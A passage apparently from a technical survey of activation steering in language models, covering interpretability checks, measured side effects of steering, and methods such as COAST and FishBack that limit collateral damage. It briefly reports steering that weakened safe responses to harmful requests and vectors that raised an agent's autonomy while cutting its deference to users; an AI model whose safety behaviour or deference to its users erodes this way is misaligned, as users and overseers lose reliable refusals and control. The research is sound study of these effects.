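Sutter and colleagues trained maps only slightly more flexible than the rotations in DAS. After rotating the space, these maps could also stretch and mix two of the coordinates. For the gender task, they trained the maps on 400 pairs and tested the patches on 50 new ones. The patches strongly affected the verb in Pythia-1B. In Qwen2-1.5B, the best patch multiplied the odds of the intended verb form by about 17, compared with about 8 for the best pure rotation. In GPT-2 Medium, the best patch multiplied the odds by about 12 with either kind of map.

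Few readers would mistake this patch for a discovery about English grammar. The carry variable in addition is more worrying because it is a reasonable hypothesis. Llama-3.1-8B gets over 99% of two-digit sums right. Pure rotations could not find a carry variable in the model, but the more flexible map found a supposed one at layer 20. Exchanging it changed answers by 10, as expected if the model carries.

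The researchers then trained the map to make the same exchange change the answer by a number other than 10. For a change of 7, for example, removing the carry from 27 + 64 had to give 84 instead of 91. No sensible method of addition uses a carry in this way, but for every number from 1 to 9, the patches succeeded in at least 96.6% of cases. Success with a change of 10 is therefore weak evidence that the model has a carry variable in that subspace.

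Two further checks supported this conclusion. In one, removing the two-dimensional subspace from the hidden state reduced accuracy on addition only from 99.1% to 98.8%, while removing random planes left it at 99.1% on average. Sutter and colleagues acknowledge that self-repair could hide part of the damage, so this check is not decisive on its own.

They also moved hidden states to points throughout the plane and recorded how the output changed. The states for sums with and without a carry differed along one diagonal, but the answer changed along the other. Unedited states of both kinds lay in a region where moving them did not change the answer. In subject-verb agreement, the states for singular and plural sentences instead lay in the regions that produced singular and plural verbs, so the natural difference between them pointed in a similar direction to the change needed to alter the output.

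The experiment shows that high interchange accuracy doesn't establish that this map found a carry variable in Llama. The model could still represent one in a nonlinear form or in a different place.

### Tests for a genuine variable

A good first step is to build the edit from differences between states that the model produces by itself, rather than training the edit to change the output. This keeps dormant directions out of the edit. In the tiny network, for example, the states for inputs of 5 and 1 differ by (4, 0, 4), which is zero in the dormant entry. The edits to the order bit likewise use differences between average states, and the tool-calling experiments patch in natural differences between requests. A natural difference may still contain several correlated properties.

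If a vector works only at many times the natural difference, as the function vectors did, its effect may also tell us little about an unedited run. Another simple check is to patch the whole activation at the same place. If that has no effect but patching a small subspace of it has a large one, the result needs a special explanation, such as a dormant direction or cancellation. Makelov and colleagues recommend searching for subspaces in the residual stream, because everything that earlier layers contribute to a position has to pass through it.

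Researchers can also check which parts of the model write to a direction and which parts use it. For the position signal in GPT-2, Makelov and colleagues calculated the direction in the residual stream that most strongly shifts the name mover heads' attention from one name to the other. It had a cosine similarity of 0.78 with the direction DAS had found, compared with about 0.03 for random directions. The earlier heads already known to signal the position also wrote to that direction. These results connect the patch to a mechanism that operates in unedited runs, a connection that the patch's effect on the answer could not establish alone.

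When a method involves training, it should also be tested on targets that the model has no reason to implement. If the same procedure can make gender control verb number, or make a carry worth 7, its success on a plausible hypothesis is much weaker evidence. The random-weights experiment in GPT-2 is a similar control. Such controls are more informative than random directions because the method searches for a useful direction under the false hypothesis just as it does under the plausible one.

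The most direct test is still to keep the edited value fixed and change what the model has to do with it. An edit that only pushes the model towards one output fails this test, as it would in the running-total example. But a learned map could combine an unrelated input property with a steering direction that changes a genuine state, and the edit would then pass because the later steps would respond correctly. Researchers therefore also need evidence that the model sets the variable from the right property of the input. Doing both is easiest in tasks like state tracking, where researchers know how the input determines the state and what each operation should do to it.

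## How much does steering change other behaviour?

An edit can act on a genuine decision and still change much of the model's other behaviour. Steering along v leaves a linear readout with weights w unchanged only if w · v = 0, and building v from examples of one behaviour does nothing to make it exactly perpendicular to the readouts for all the others. The size of these side effects has to be measured.

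In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) steered Gemma-3-4B, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-7B towards one behaviour at a time. They scored the answers on 67 behaviours, including using analogies, showing empathy and making minimal changes to code.

### Measuring 67 behaviours at once

Each steering vector was the difference in mean activations between the two sides of about 50 prompt pairs, and was added at one middle layer and at every token. In the three models, 52, 52 and 47 vectors reliably changed the behaviour they were built to change. Only these vectors were included as sources of side effects, but all 67 behaviours were included as possible targets.

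A side effect can appear only where the prompt gives it an opportunity. Empathy, for example, hardly matters in an answer about sorting a list. The researchers therefore used six sets of 16 prompts, including vague requests, broken code, angry customers and borderline safety questions. They then took four steps:

1. For each vector, find the widest range of strengths, from −c to c, that does not make the text degenerate.
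2. Generate four answers to each prompt at each of five evenly spaced strengths in that range.
3. Have a separate model, Gemma-4-31B, rate every answer for all 67 behaviours, mostly on a scale from 1 to 4.
4. For each prompt and behaviour, fit a straight line to the ratings as a function of strength, and average the slopes over the 96 prompts.

The effect of steering behaviour i on behaviour j is then

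effect = (average slope) × (width of the range)

Suppose the ratings are 2.0, 2.1, 2.2, 2.3 and 2.4 at strengths of −0.04, −0.02, 0, 0.02 and 0.04. The slope is 5 and the range is 0.08 wide, so the effect across the whole range, from negative to positive steering, is 0.4 points. A user who goes from no steering to the maximum would see about half of that.

Measuring the full set of effects required about 128,000 answers per model. Ong and colleagues counted an effect as real if the slopes were consistent enough across prompts, after a correction that limits false positives to about 5% of the effects found. Matrices built from separate halves of the prompts had rank correlations with each other of 0.73 to 0.86.

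A second judge model from another family agreed closely with the first on a subset of answers, with a rank correlation of 0.93. But when one of the researchers rated 15 behaviours without seeing the judge's scores, only four behaviours met the agreement threshold set in advance. Even at 7.5 times the usual strength, steering in random directions changed the ratings by only about 0.007 points, well below the roughly 0.1 points that the main experiment could detect. This control used only six cases and one random seed.

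### Many side effects, one main pattern

Between 33% and 50% of the pairs tested showed a significant effect, so an average vector changed 22 to 33 other behaviours. The median significant effect was 0.20 to 0.25 points. Some of the largest effects in Gemma-3-4B were:

| Steered towards | Behaviour affected | Change in rating |
|---|---|---|
| Explaining policies clearly | Taking initiative | +1.09 |
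| Minimal answers | Giving examples | −0.92 |
| Adding security defences to code | Taking initiative | +0.92 |
| Using analogies | Simplicity for novices | +0.89 |

One pattern accounted for about 64% of the variance in each model's matrix. It runs from short, punchy answers to ones in which the model takes more initiative, gives more examples and explains more background. A vector for almost any helpful habit also tends to make the model elaborate more.

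Overlapping definitions of the behaviours, or a judge that rewards long answers, seem to explain only part of the pattern. In the ratings of unsteered answers, the strongest pattern explained only 9% to 10% of the variance, and a model based on answer length explained at most 19% of the steering effects. About half of the significant effects changed little after the researchers removed the main pattern.

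*Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* (2026) reports something similar for five traits of an agent. Every vector mainly increased autonomy and reduced deference to the user. The vectors for persistence and risk calibration changed autonomy by 1.29 standard deviations, but changed the traits they were meant to steer by only 0.52 and 0.40. The vectors still encouraged different actions. With the tool-use vector, 88% of the model's tool calls were web searches, while with the autonomy vector 48% ran code and 44% were searches.

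### Why the cosine between vectors is a poor forecast

In Gemma-3-4B, steering towards thoroughness made the model disclose more uncertainty, but steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. Among pairs of behaviours with significant effects in both directions, 18% to 26% had opposite signs like this. When Ong and colleagues repeatedly split the prompts in half, both signs recurred in both halves at least 95% of the time.

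Steering can have asymmetric effects on two behaviours because the direction used to steer a behaviour can differ from the readout that determines it. For example, suppose the steering directions for thoroughness and uncertainty are v_T = (1, 0) and v_U = (0, 1), and their readout weights are w_T = (1, −1) and w_U = (1, 1). Adding v_T then raises the uncertainty readout by 1, while adding v_U lowers the thoroughness readout by 1.

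| Steering direction | Change in thoroughness | Change in uncertainty disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| v_T | +1 | +1 |
| v_U | −1 | +1 |

The vectors v_T and v_U each increase their own target behaviour, but their effects on each other's target behaviour have opposite signs. The cosine between them, like any other measure of similarity, is the same in either order. A forecast based on similarity must therefore give both side effects the same sign, so at least one prediction will be wrong.

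Across the three matrices, the cosine explained at most 19% of the variation in effects on behaviours held out from the fit. The best of several adjusted versions explained 23%, but the best version differed between models and could only be chosen using the measured effects. A common safety check is to compute the cosine between a vector and the refusal direction. This cosine did not correlate positively with the measured effect on refusal, so a low value is poor evidence that a vector won't change refusal.

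Asymmetry explains only part of this failure. If the two effects have opposite signs in a quarter of mutual pairs, a symmetric forecast could in principle still get seven signs in eight right. The cosine also does not measure how easily the target behaviour changes, and the identity of the target alone accounted for 34% to 49% of the variance in the size of effects. *How Far Can You Steer?* reports a similar pattern across four models and seven behaviours: the cosine had a rank correlation of 0.29 with the signed effect of one vector on another behaviour, but only 0.04 when the signs were ignored.

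### Forecasting side effects without steering

Ong and colleagues developed a forecast that treats the steered behaviour and the affected behaviour differently. It uses only unsteered answers, between 1,288 and 2,039 per model:

1. Record the hidden states at the steering layer and at a readout layer four or five layers later.
2. For each behaviour j, train a linear probe r_j that predicts the judge's rating from the later state.
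3. Fit a matrix W that predicts the later state from the earlier one.
4. Multiply the steering direction vᵢ by W to estimate the change that reaches the later layer, and take its dot product with the probe:

forecast = r_j · (Wvᵢ)

A positive value predicts an increase in behaviour j. Swapping i and j changes both the probe and the steering direction, so the predicted effect of steering i on j can differ from that of steering j on i. In the example with thoroughness and uncertainty, the forecast gets all four signs right if W leaves vectors unchanged and the probes match the readouts.

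The main test covered the 37 to 46 behaviours per model that the probes could recognise reliably, treating each in turn as new. The rank correlation between predicted and measured effects was 0.27 to 0.39, compared with 0.14 to 0.28 for the cosine. Because the measurements were noisy, even a perfect forecast would have reached only about 0.79 to 0.91.

The forecast did better on signs, getting 68% to 78% right among the tenth of effects it predicted to be largest. Always guessing the more common sign would have scored 50% to 58%. But the cosine scored 66% to 75% on its own largest predictions, and the difference was not statistically significant in any model. The forecast's clearer advantages are that it ranks effects better and can be used more widely, since it needs only a probe for the target behaviour, not a working steering vector.

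It also missed most of the largest effects. The tenth it flagged contained only 18% to 23% of the effects that turned out to be in the largest tenth, although it gave the right sign for at least 90% of those. A simple average of how much each target had changed under other vectors was better at finding large effects, but researchers can compute it only after steering many other behaviours.

Most of the error came from the probes. When the researchers ran the edit and gave the probes the actual change in the hidden state, the correlations rose only slightly, to between 0.27 and 0.45. When they instead refitted the readouts to the measured effects of other vectors, the correlation for new vectors rose to between 0.65 and 0.70. The change in the hidden state therefore contains much more information about side effects than probes trained on ordinary text can extract.

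At its present accuracy, the forecast is useful for deciding which behaviours to check first. It could also help choose constraints for methods that minimise unintended changes to other behaviour, but it can't replace testing the steered model.

### Effects on general ability

How much general ability a model loses depends heavily on how strongly it is steered. *How Far Can You Steer?* limited the drop in accuracy on three multiple-choice benchmarks to 1, 3 or 5 percentage points. For each vector and sign, it then chose the strength within that limit that had the largest effect on the target behaviour. The test was strict, because the lower end of the 95% confidence interval had to stay within the limit.

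With the 1-point limit, 32 of 56 cases allowed no steering. Only 9 of the other 24 both changed the target behaviour and stayed within the limit on new questions. With a 3-point limit, 40 of 55 cases did both. Some of the failures under the 1-point limit may reflect wide confidence intervals rather than real losses.

The 3-point limit applied only to the three benchmarks. At the strengths chosen under that limit, perplexity on Wikipedia text rose by 6.6% on average, and accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, fell by 10.2 points. The maths test had only 64 questions, and the fall was statistically clear in 14 of 56 cases.

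Without a limit, the losses can be much larger. In *Mind the Performance Gap*, Sprejer, Stanchi and colleagues (2026) tested Auto Steer, a Goodfire tool that finds and edits sparse-autoencoder features for a requested behaviour. They requested 14 styles, such as humorous or professional, while the models answered exam questions. Accuracy fell from 64% to 46% in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and from 86% to 73% in a 70-billion-parameter one. Asking for the style in the prompt caused no loss, though it changed the style less. Answers without a valid answer tag counted as wrong, so some of the loss may come from broken formatting.

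*Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared 23 methods of adding a concept to a model's answers. Side effects generally grew with the intended effect, and any activation method that expressed the concept more strongly than prompting also caused more side effects. The table gives three examples from Gemma-2-2B, with each quantity rated from 0 to 2. A-PSR trains steering vectors at every layer and adjusts their strength at each token.

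| Method | Gain in concept | Loss of relevance | Loss of fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.96 | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| A-PSR | 1.31 | 0.48 | 0.07 |
| Difference of means | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.26 |

For prompts in four other languages, the difference-of-means vector expressed the concept just as strongly, but the losses roughly doubled, to 0.61 and 0.58.

The comparison may put simple vectors at a disadvantage, because it applied them at layer 20 of 26, which may not be their best layer. The task also makes some loss of relevance unavoidable, because the concept is often unrelated to the question.

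### Which related behaviours stay intact?

Benchmarks of general ability can miss changes in behaviours closely related to the one being steered. In *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?* (2026), Goyal and Daumé examined steering to reduce over-refusal, the tendency to reject harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as how to make a realistic prop knife for a play. A specific edit should make the model answer these requests without affecting its general abilities or its refusal of harmful requests.

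The study tested five methods in four models and included refusals of harmful requests in the data used to build the edits. The table gives the range of changes across the methods, in percentage points.

| Model | Harmless requests answered | General knowledge | Safe responses to harmful requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | +4 to +10 | −8 to +3 | −10 to +1 |
| Qwen 7B | +4 to +10 | −29 to −1 | −3 to +5 |
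| Llama 3B | +16 to +32 | −8 to +2 | −8 to +1 |
| Gemma 2B | +9 to +18 | −1 to 0 | +4 |

Steering mostly left general knowledge, maths and fluency intact. The exception was a vector trained directly on example answers, which cut Qwen's accuracy on general knowledge from 62% to 33%. Responses to openly harmful requests also changed little in most cases. But safety behaviour became less reliable in all four models under conditions unlike those used to build the edits. A stable average on one set of prompts does not prove that the behaviour is preserved on every input.

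Steering can also improve safety as a side effect. *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering* (2026) suggests that vectors for character traits partly overlap with refusal, and reports that this overlap mostly improved safety in its tests.

An edit against sycophancy also needs testing with users who are right, because a model that disagrees with mistaken users may have become more truthful or merely more contrary. Luo and colleagues tested 64 facts, each presented once by a user who had it wrong and once by a user who had it right. Across two models and two scoring methods, scores improved in all four combinations when the user was wrong, but fell in three of them when the user was right.

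### Specific side effects and general damage

A collateral change may come from the chosen direction, or it may be damage that any large edit would cause. Reversing the vector helps to separate the two. A change proportional to α reverses sign with the vector, while general damage usually doesn't. If E(α) is the change from the unsteered score, then

reversing part = [E(α) − E(−α)] / 2

non-reversing part = [E(α) + E(−α)] / 2

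The written answers in *How Far Can You Steer?* illustrate the difference. A judge model rated each behaviour from 0 to 4, and the last two columns show the results of applying these formulas to the average ratings.

| Behaviour | Negative, no and positive steering | Reversing part | Non-reversing part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 1.35, 2.29, 2.77 | 0.71 | −0.23 |
| Refusal | 2.25, 2.62, 2.51 | 0.13 | −0.24 |
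| Hallucination | 2.08, 1.86, 2.08 | 0 | +0.22 |

Steering controlled sycophancy, but steering in either direction increased hallucination, as general damage to the model would. This distinction between control and general damage is rough, because the positive and negative steering strengths were not always equal and scores cannot go past the ends of the scale.

Luo and colleagues tested random directions matched to the real vector by their effect on unrelated text. On average, these produced 26.5% of the real vector's effect on sycophancy. A random direction is as likely as its opposite, so effects that reverse with the direction should average out to zero. The remaining average therefore suggests a general disturbance that happened to favour the intended answer. We can't simply subtract it from the real vector's effect, because the real vector shifted the score by 4.23 and its opposite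 shifted it by −3.90, so the part that doesn't reverse is only 0.17.

General damage can also work against the intended effect. In *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), steering raised Gemma-3-12B's average rating in one test from 3.48 to 3.82, while random edits of equal length lowered ratings in all 20 runs. A single random direction is a less informative control than several, because it may have its own effect. In *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026), the one random direction used as a control changed the measured behaviour by 6.6 and 7.8 percentage points at the two highest strengths.

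Yang and colleagues found that weak steering sometimes produced small improvements in unrelated scores. Reversing the steering direction removed or reversed these gains, which would not happen if they came from generic noise.

The 67-behaviour matrix mostly records side effects that reverse when the steering strength changes sign. Its slopes are calculated from strengths on both sides of zero, so damage that lowers a rating equally at −c and c produces a slope of zero. Ong and colleagues found only slight curvature within their ranges, which they had chosen to avoid degenerate text. At greater strengths, a behaviour could deteriorate badly in both directions and still have a slope near zero.

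## Can changes to other behaviour be limited by design?

Testing a steered model detects side effects after they have occurred. For some side effects, researchers can use simple algebra to calculate an upper limit in advance, and they can choose an edit that makes this limit zero.

### How far a linear readout can move

An edit δ changes a linear readout r(h) = r · h + b by exactly r · δ, which can never exceed the product of the two lengths:

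|r · δ| ≤ ‖r‖‖δ‖

The exact change depends on the edit's direction, while the cap on the right holds for every edit of the same length.

Both can keep a second discrete decision unchanged. Let r be the difference between the output vectors of that decision's two leading options, and let M be its margin. The top option stays ahead of the runner-up as long as |r · δ| is less than M. If there are more than two options, the same condition must hold for each rival, with its own r and M.

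In the earlier three-option example, h = (2, 1, 0), and the shortest edit that brought B level with A was (−0.4, 0, 0.8), with length 0.894. Suppose r = (0, 1, 1) gives the logit difference for another decision, so the margin is r · h = 1. The edit raises this margin by 0.8, to 1.8, and even a drop of 0.8 would not have flipped the decision. But the cap on the change is 1.414 × 0.894 = 1.26, which is more than the margin, so the edit's length alone could not have ruled out a flip.

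Steering applies one vector v to many prompts, so the condition becomes a limit on the strength α. To flip the intended decision, α must exceed m / (g · v), where g is the target's output vector minus the selected option's. To protect the other decision, α must stay below M / |r · v|. If m = 2, g · v = 3, M = 1 and r · v = −1, any α between 0.67 and 1 flips the intended decision and leaves the other unchanged. If r · v = −2, the upper limit falls to 0.5, and no strength of this vector can do both. A limit for a whole set of prompts must use the smallest M among them.

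### A cap for nonlinear readouts

A nonlinear readout f has a Lipschitz constant L if its output never changes by more than L times the length of the change in its input:

|f(h + δ) − f(h)| ≤ L‖δ‖

For a linear readout, the smallest such L is ‖r‖. If f is the logit difference of a second decision, no edit shorter than M / L can flip that decision.

In principle, this bound covers everything after the edited layer, because the layers' constants multiply. If one layer has a constant of 2 and the next has a constant of 3, the two together have a constant of at most 6. Over many layers, the product quickly becomes too large to be useful. A transformer block adds its output F(h) to h, so its constant can be as high as 1 plus that of F. Even if F halves every difference between two inputs, the guaranteed constant for the block is 1.5. Twenty such blocks give 1.5²⁰, or about 3,300, so the bound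 only guarantees that an edit of length 0.01 changes the output by at most about 33.

The real response is usually far smaller, because multiplying the constants assumes that each layer amplifies exactly the direction that the previous layer amplified most. Suppose one layer doubles the first entry of the state and halves the second, and the next layer does the reverse. Together they leave every state unchanged, so their true constant is 1, but the product of their constants is 4. With ten such pairs, the product is about a million, while the true constant is still 1.

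A global constant must also hold for states that no prompt produces. RMSNorm, for example, greatly magnifies differences between very short state vectors because it divides by their length. A useful cap for a deep network must therefore apply only to a particular set of inputs.

### The smallest flipping edit that leaves chosen readouts fixed

A researcher who knows which readouts to protect can require them not to move at all. Write these readouts as the rows of a matrix R, and assume that none is a combination of the others. The edit must satisfy g · δ = m, to produce a tie, and Rδ = 0. The matrix

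P = I − Rᵀ(RRᵀ)⁻¹R

removes from any vector the part that lies along the rows of R. A permitted edit has no such part, so Pδ = δ and g · δ = (Pg) · δ. Only the component Pg of g can therefore help to close the margin. By the same argument as for the unconstrained edit, the shortest solution points along Pg:

δ = m Pg / (gᵀPg)

The edit's length is m / ‖Pg‖. If Pg = 0, the margin depends only on the protected readouts, so no edit can change the margin without also changing a protected readout.

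With a single readout at an angle θ to g, the length of Pg is ‖g‖ sin θ, so the constraint makes the edit 1 / sin θ times as long. In the example, g = (−1, 0, 2), m = 2 and r = (0, 1, 1):

Pg = (−1, 0, 2) − (2/2)(0, 1, 1) = (−1, −1, 1)

δ = (2/3)(−1, −1, 1) = (−2/3, −2/3, 2/3)

This edit moves r by 0, compared with 0.8 for the unconstrained edit, but it is 29% longer (1.155 versus 0.894). It leaves A and B tied at 1.67 and C at 0. If the cosine between r and g were 0.99, the edit would have to be about 7 times as long as the unconstrained one.

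The length of the edit depends more on the angles between g and the protected readouts than on the number of readouts. With k random readouts in a space of d dimensions, the squared length of Pg falls by a fraction k/d on average. Protecting 1,000 random readouts in a 4,096-dimensional state therefore lengthens the edit by about 15%, but protecting a single readout almost parallel to g can lengthen it far more.

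### What the constraint leaves out

The guarantee covers only the readouts in R. For example, the unconstrained edit leaves the readout q = (0, 1, 0) unchanged, but the constrained edit lowers it by 0.67. The constrained edit is also longer, which raises the upper bound on how much a readout outside R can change.

Even a protected readout can change if the model normalises the state before using it. In the example, r · h stays at 1, but the length of the state falls from 2.24 to 1.53, so the value after RMSNorm rises by 46%. The sign cannot change, so a decision based on the sign is unaffected, but a later computation that depends on the size of the value can change.

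When the edit is in an earlier layer, g and the rows of R are gradients, so the protected quantities stay fixed only to first order. A threshold in a later layer can change these quantities, just as it can make the estimated flipping strength inaccurate.

When a probe is fitted to labelled text, keeping its output constant protects the behaviour only if the behaviour depends on the same direction as the probe. The probes of Ong and colleagues predicted side effects poorly, so keeping the outputs of similar probes constant would leave much of the behaviour free to change.

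### Weighting the cost of different directions

Instead of forbidding some changes, a researcher can make them expensive. Let the cost of an edit be δᵀΣδ, where the matrix Σ assigns a cost to each direction. To minimise the cost subject to g · δ = m, set its gradient, 2Σδ, equal to a multiple of g. Then δ must be a multiple of Σ⁻¹g, and the constraint fixes the multiple:

δ = m Σ⁻¹g / (gᵀΣ⁻¹g)

If every direction costs the same, Σ is the identity matrix and this is the unconstrained edit again. If Σ = I + c rrᵀ, moving the readout r carries an extra penalty c. In the example, this gives:

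| Penalty c | Change in r | Length of the edit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.894 |
| 1 | 0.36 | 0.979 |
| 10 | 0.06 | 1.120 |
| Unlimited | 0 | 1.155 |

A penalty of 1 cuts the side effect, the change in r, by 55% and adds 10% to the length. Removing the remaining 45% adds almost twice as much length again.

### COAST

The weighted cost is useful even when nobody can list the readouts to protect. In Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering*, the method is COAST, short for collateral-damage minimizing activation steering. It imagines a population of features, each a direction f, and defines collateral damage as the average squared change along them:

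average of (f · (x − h))² = (x − h)ᵀΣ(x − h)

Here x is the edited state and Σ is the average of ffᵀ. The features are unknown, so COAST substitutes the average of hhᵀ over ordinary activations. This penalizes changes more heavily along directions in which activations are often large. Suppose the squared activations average 4 along the first axis and 1 along the second. With g = (1, 1) and m = 1, the plain edit is (0.5, 0.5), but the weighted edit is (0.2, 0.8), which makes most of the change along the second axis.

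COAST also fixes the length of the state. It scales h to length 1 and requires x to have length 1 and a chosen cosine α with the steering direction d. These two conditions confine x to a curved surface, so the closed formula above no longer applies. The method runs in four steps:

1. Rotate h straight towards or away from d until the cosine is α. This is spherical linear interpolation, or Slerp.
2. Compute the gradient of the collateral damage at that point.
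3. Take a step that reduces the damage and keeps both the length and the cosine fixed.
4. Restore the original length of the state.

If all directions are penalised equally, Slerp is already optimal. Nguyen and colleagues proved that when the penalties differ, following the gradient continuously leads to the best point on the surface. In their experiments they took a single step to save time, so the proof doesn't guarantee that the edits they tested were optimal.

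They estimated a separate cost matrix at two places in every layer, using 100,000 tokens of web text. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers and states of 4,096 numbers, so the full matrices contain about 1.1 billion entries, roughly an eighth of the model's parameter count. Steering slowed text generation by 0.9% to 4.0%. The extra step made generation at most about 1.5% slower than with Slerp.

### What the cost matrix adds

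Nguyen and colleagues tested how often steering produced the target behaviour and how accurately the steered models answered six sets of 100 general questions. At equal success rates, accuracy was up to 20% higher with COAST than with plain vector addition. Angular Steering, which rotates the state within a fixed plane, preserved accuracy but often failed to produce the target behaviour, succeeding less than 10% of the time in Gemma-2-9B.

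Slerp is the most informative comparison because it differs from COAST only in the step that uses the cost matrix. The table averages over all steering strengths.

| Model | Success with Slerp | Success with COAST | Accuracy with Slerp | Accuracy with COAST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 52.7% | 54.8% | 60.1% | 60.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 51.7% | 52.1% | 66.0% | 65.7% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 19.3% | 19.5% | 71.9% | 72.2% |
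| Qwen2.5-14B | 7.6% | 6.9% | 71.4% | 71.4% |

The differences in accuracy amount to about two questions in 600. Most of the advantage over plain addition therefore seems to come from keeping the state's length fixed, which Slerp also does. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that a finer choice of step size would remove the cases where Slerp did better.

The experiments also tested a narrower kind of steering than the theory allows. To avoid large rotations of unrelated states, they set each state's target cosine with d to the desired cosine multiplied by the absolute value of the original cosine. For example, a state with an original cosine of 0.2 and a desired cosine of 0.5 had a target of 0.1. Because the desired cosine lies between −1 and 1, this procedure can weaken or reverse an existing component along d but cannot make it larger.

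Nguyen and colleagues support their measure of collateral damage by reporting that it had a correlation below −0.9 with accuracy on all six question sets in Qwen2.5-14B. However, they got the data points for this correlation by varying the steering strength. Stronger steering raises the measured damage and lowers accuracy, so any quantity that grows with strength would probably show a similar correlation.

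The size of activations along a direction isn't a reliable measure of how much the output depends on it. COAST penalizes changes less along directions where activations are normally small, and these may include dormant directions like the one in the tiny network of Makelov and colleagues. Pushing the state along them could take it outside the range that the model normally produces. To keep the edited state typical, a researcher would instead penalize changes along low-variance directions more heavily.

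### Measuring the cost by the change in the output

The cost can instead come from the model's own sensitivity. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *FishBack*, use the matrix

G = JᵀHJ

where J is the Jacobian from the edited layer to the final state and H is the covariance of the tokens' output vectors, weighted by their current probabilities. For small edits, ½δᵀGδ approximates the resulting KL divergence in the next-token probabilities. With G in place of Σ, the closed formula gives the edit that achieves a required change in a concept while moving the output probabilities least. FishBack then recomputes G at the new state and repeats, so that several small steps can add up to a large change.

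The tests changed the form of a verb, such as from "run" to "runs", "running" or "ran". Wang and colleagues compared all methods at the same amount of change in verb form and measured the KL divergence among the remaining tokens. In GPT-2 small, the median divergence with competing methods was 1.4 to 6.5 times as high as with FishBack. In two models with 8 billion parameters, it was 1.8 to 3.6 times as high in early and middle layers.

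A closer control weighted all directions equally. Its median divergence was 1.3 times FishBack's in GPT-2 small, 1.8 times in Llama-3-8B and 2.5 times in Qwen3-8B, so the matrix did help. But FishBack needs a few hundred partial runs of an 8-billion-parameter model for each case, which is far more computation than COAST's single multiplication at each edit. The result also covers only the next token for three grammatical changes, and side effects later in an answer could differ.

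### Linear gain and quadratic loss

These methods choose the direction of an edit, but its strength also matters. In *Tradeoffs Between Alignment and Helpfulness in Language Models with Steering Methods*, Wolf, Wies and colleagues (2024) compare how quickly the benefit and the damage grow as an edit gets stronger. They define alignment, B, as the probability of desired answers minus the probability of undesired ones, so it ranges from −1 to 1. They define helpfulness as the probability of the correct answer to an unrelated question.

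Their first theorem gives a lower bound on alignment at steering strength α:

B ≥ tanh(½Δλα + arctanh(B₀))

B₀ is the alignment without steering, and λ is how far the final state moves per unit of steering strength α. Δ is the least amount by which each unit of that movement raises the logit of any desired answer relative to any undesired one. (The published theorem omits the factor of ½, but the proof includes it.) If B₀ = −0.5, desired answers start with a 25% probability. With Δλ = 1 and α = 2, the lower bound on alignment is 0.42, so their probability rises to at least 71%.

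The gain is roughly linear while B is far from −1 and 1. At α = 0, the bound rises at a rate of ½Δλ(1 − B₀²). For a model with B₀ = −0.99, that rate is only 2% of the maximum, so weak steering may have very little effect.

The second theorem is an upper bound on helpfulness:

P(correct) ≤ P₀ / (P₀ + (1 − P₀) a (1 − ε)(1 + ½κ²α²))

P₀ is the probability without steering, and κ describes how strongly steering disturbs the logits. The analysis covers the T most probable tokens, and ε is the total probability of the rest. The constant a is at most 0.5. The bound holds with probability 1 − 2/T, or 80% for T = 10.

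When steering is weak and its effects on different questions cancel on average, the loss in accuracy grows roughly with the square of the steering strength. Suppose a model gives the correct answer a probability of 70% on two questions, and steering raises its log-odds by 0.5 on one and lowers them by 0.5 on the other. The average probability falls by 1.0 percentage point. If the shifts double to 1, it falls by 3.7 points, nearly four times as much. But if steering lowered the log-odds by 0.5 on both questions, the average would fall by 11.4 points, and the loss from weak steering would be roughly proportional to its strength.

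Wolf and colleagues conclude that weak steering is efficient, because a linear gain at first exceeds a quadratic loss. The second theorem can't establish this, because its upper bound on helpfulness gives only a minimum loss. The actual loss at small α could be much larger.

The bound also starts above the model's actual performance. With P₀ = 80%, a = 0.5 and ε = 0.1, it is 90% at α = 0 and falls below 80% only once κα exceeds about 1.56. Wolf and colleagues fitted κ values of 0.33 to 0.66 to their data, so the theorem does not establish any loss until the steering strength α exceeds a threshold between 2.4 and 4.7, depending on κ.

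The evidence that weak steering does little harm to other abilities therefore comes from experiments. In Llama 2 13B and its chat version, a strength of 2.5 was enough to change the sign of B for every behaviour tested, while the probability of correct answers to exam questions fell only moderately. Performance on programming problems peaked near α = 0 and declined along a similar curve.

### Testing the assumptions

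The theorems rest on three assumptions, which Wolf and colleagues tested separately:

| Assumption | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The final state moves in proportion to α | Change in the logits at different strengths | Roughly linear for small α |
| The movement favours every desired answer over every undesired one | Distance between the averages of the two groups | The averages moved apart |
| Effects on answers to unrelated questions are random | Changes in the ten most probable tokens on exam questions | Approximately a normal distribution |

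The second test is weaker than the assumption, because the gap between two averages can widen even if some undesired answer gains on a desired one. It also gave Δλ values of 0.1 to 0.4, whereas fitting the measured alignment curves required 0.5 to 3. A relaxed version of the theorem allows a few exceptions but holds only up to a certain steering strength.

The first assumption fails at large α. Wolf and colleagues conclude that a large enough vector can guarantee an aligned answer, because the bound approaches 1 as α grows. But Taimeskhanov and colleagues proved that the logits level off in a model that normalises its states, so alignment may level off well below 1.

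The side effects of steering could plausibly be random on exam questions about genetics or law, but not on behaviours related to the one being steered. The side effects that Ong and colleagues measured are consistent and don't cancel over many prompts, so the argument for a quadratic loss doesn't apply to them.

### Leaving ordinary inputs unedited

Another approach protects inputs instead of readouts. If the edit is zero for a given hidden state, every readout of that state stays the same, including those nobody thought to name. Sheng, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaSteer*, use this to make a model refuse malicious prompts without affecting benign ones. Their edit depends linearly on the state:

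δ = λDh

where λ is the strength and D is a learned matrix. They collect the last-token states of many benign prompts and find the directions in which these states have no component, called the null space. D first projects h onto the null space, so it gives zero for each of the benign states. A regression then fits the rest of D so that Dh is close to a refusal vector v for malicious prompts.

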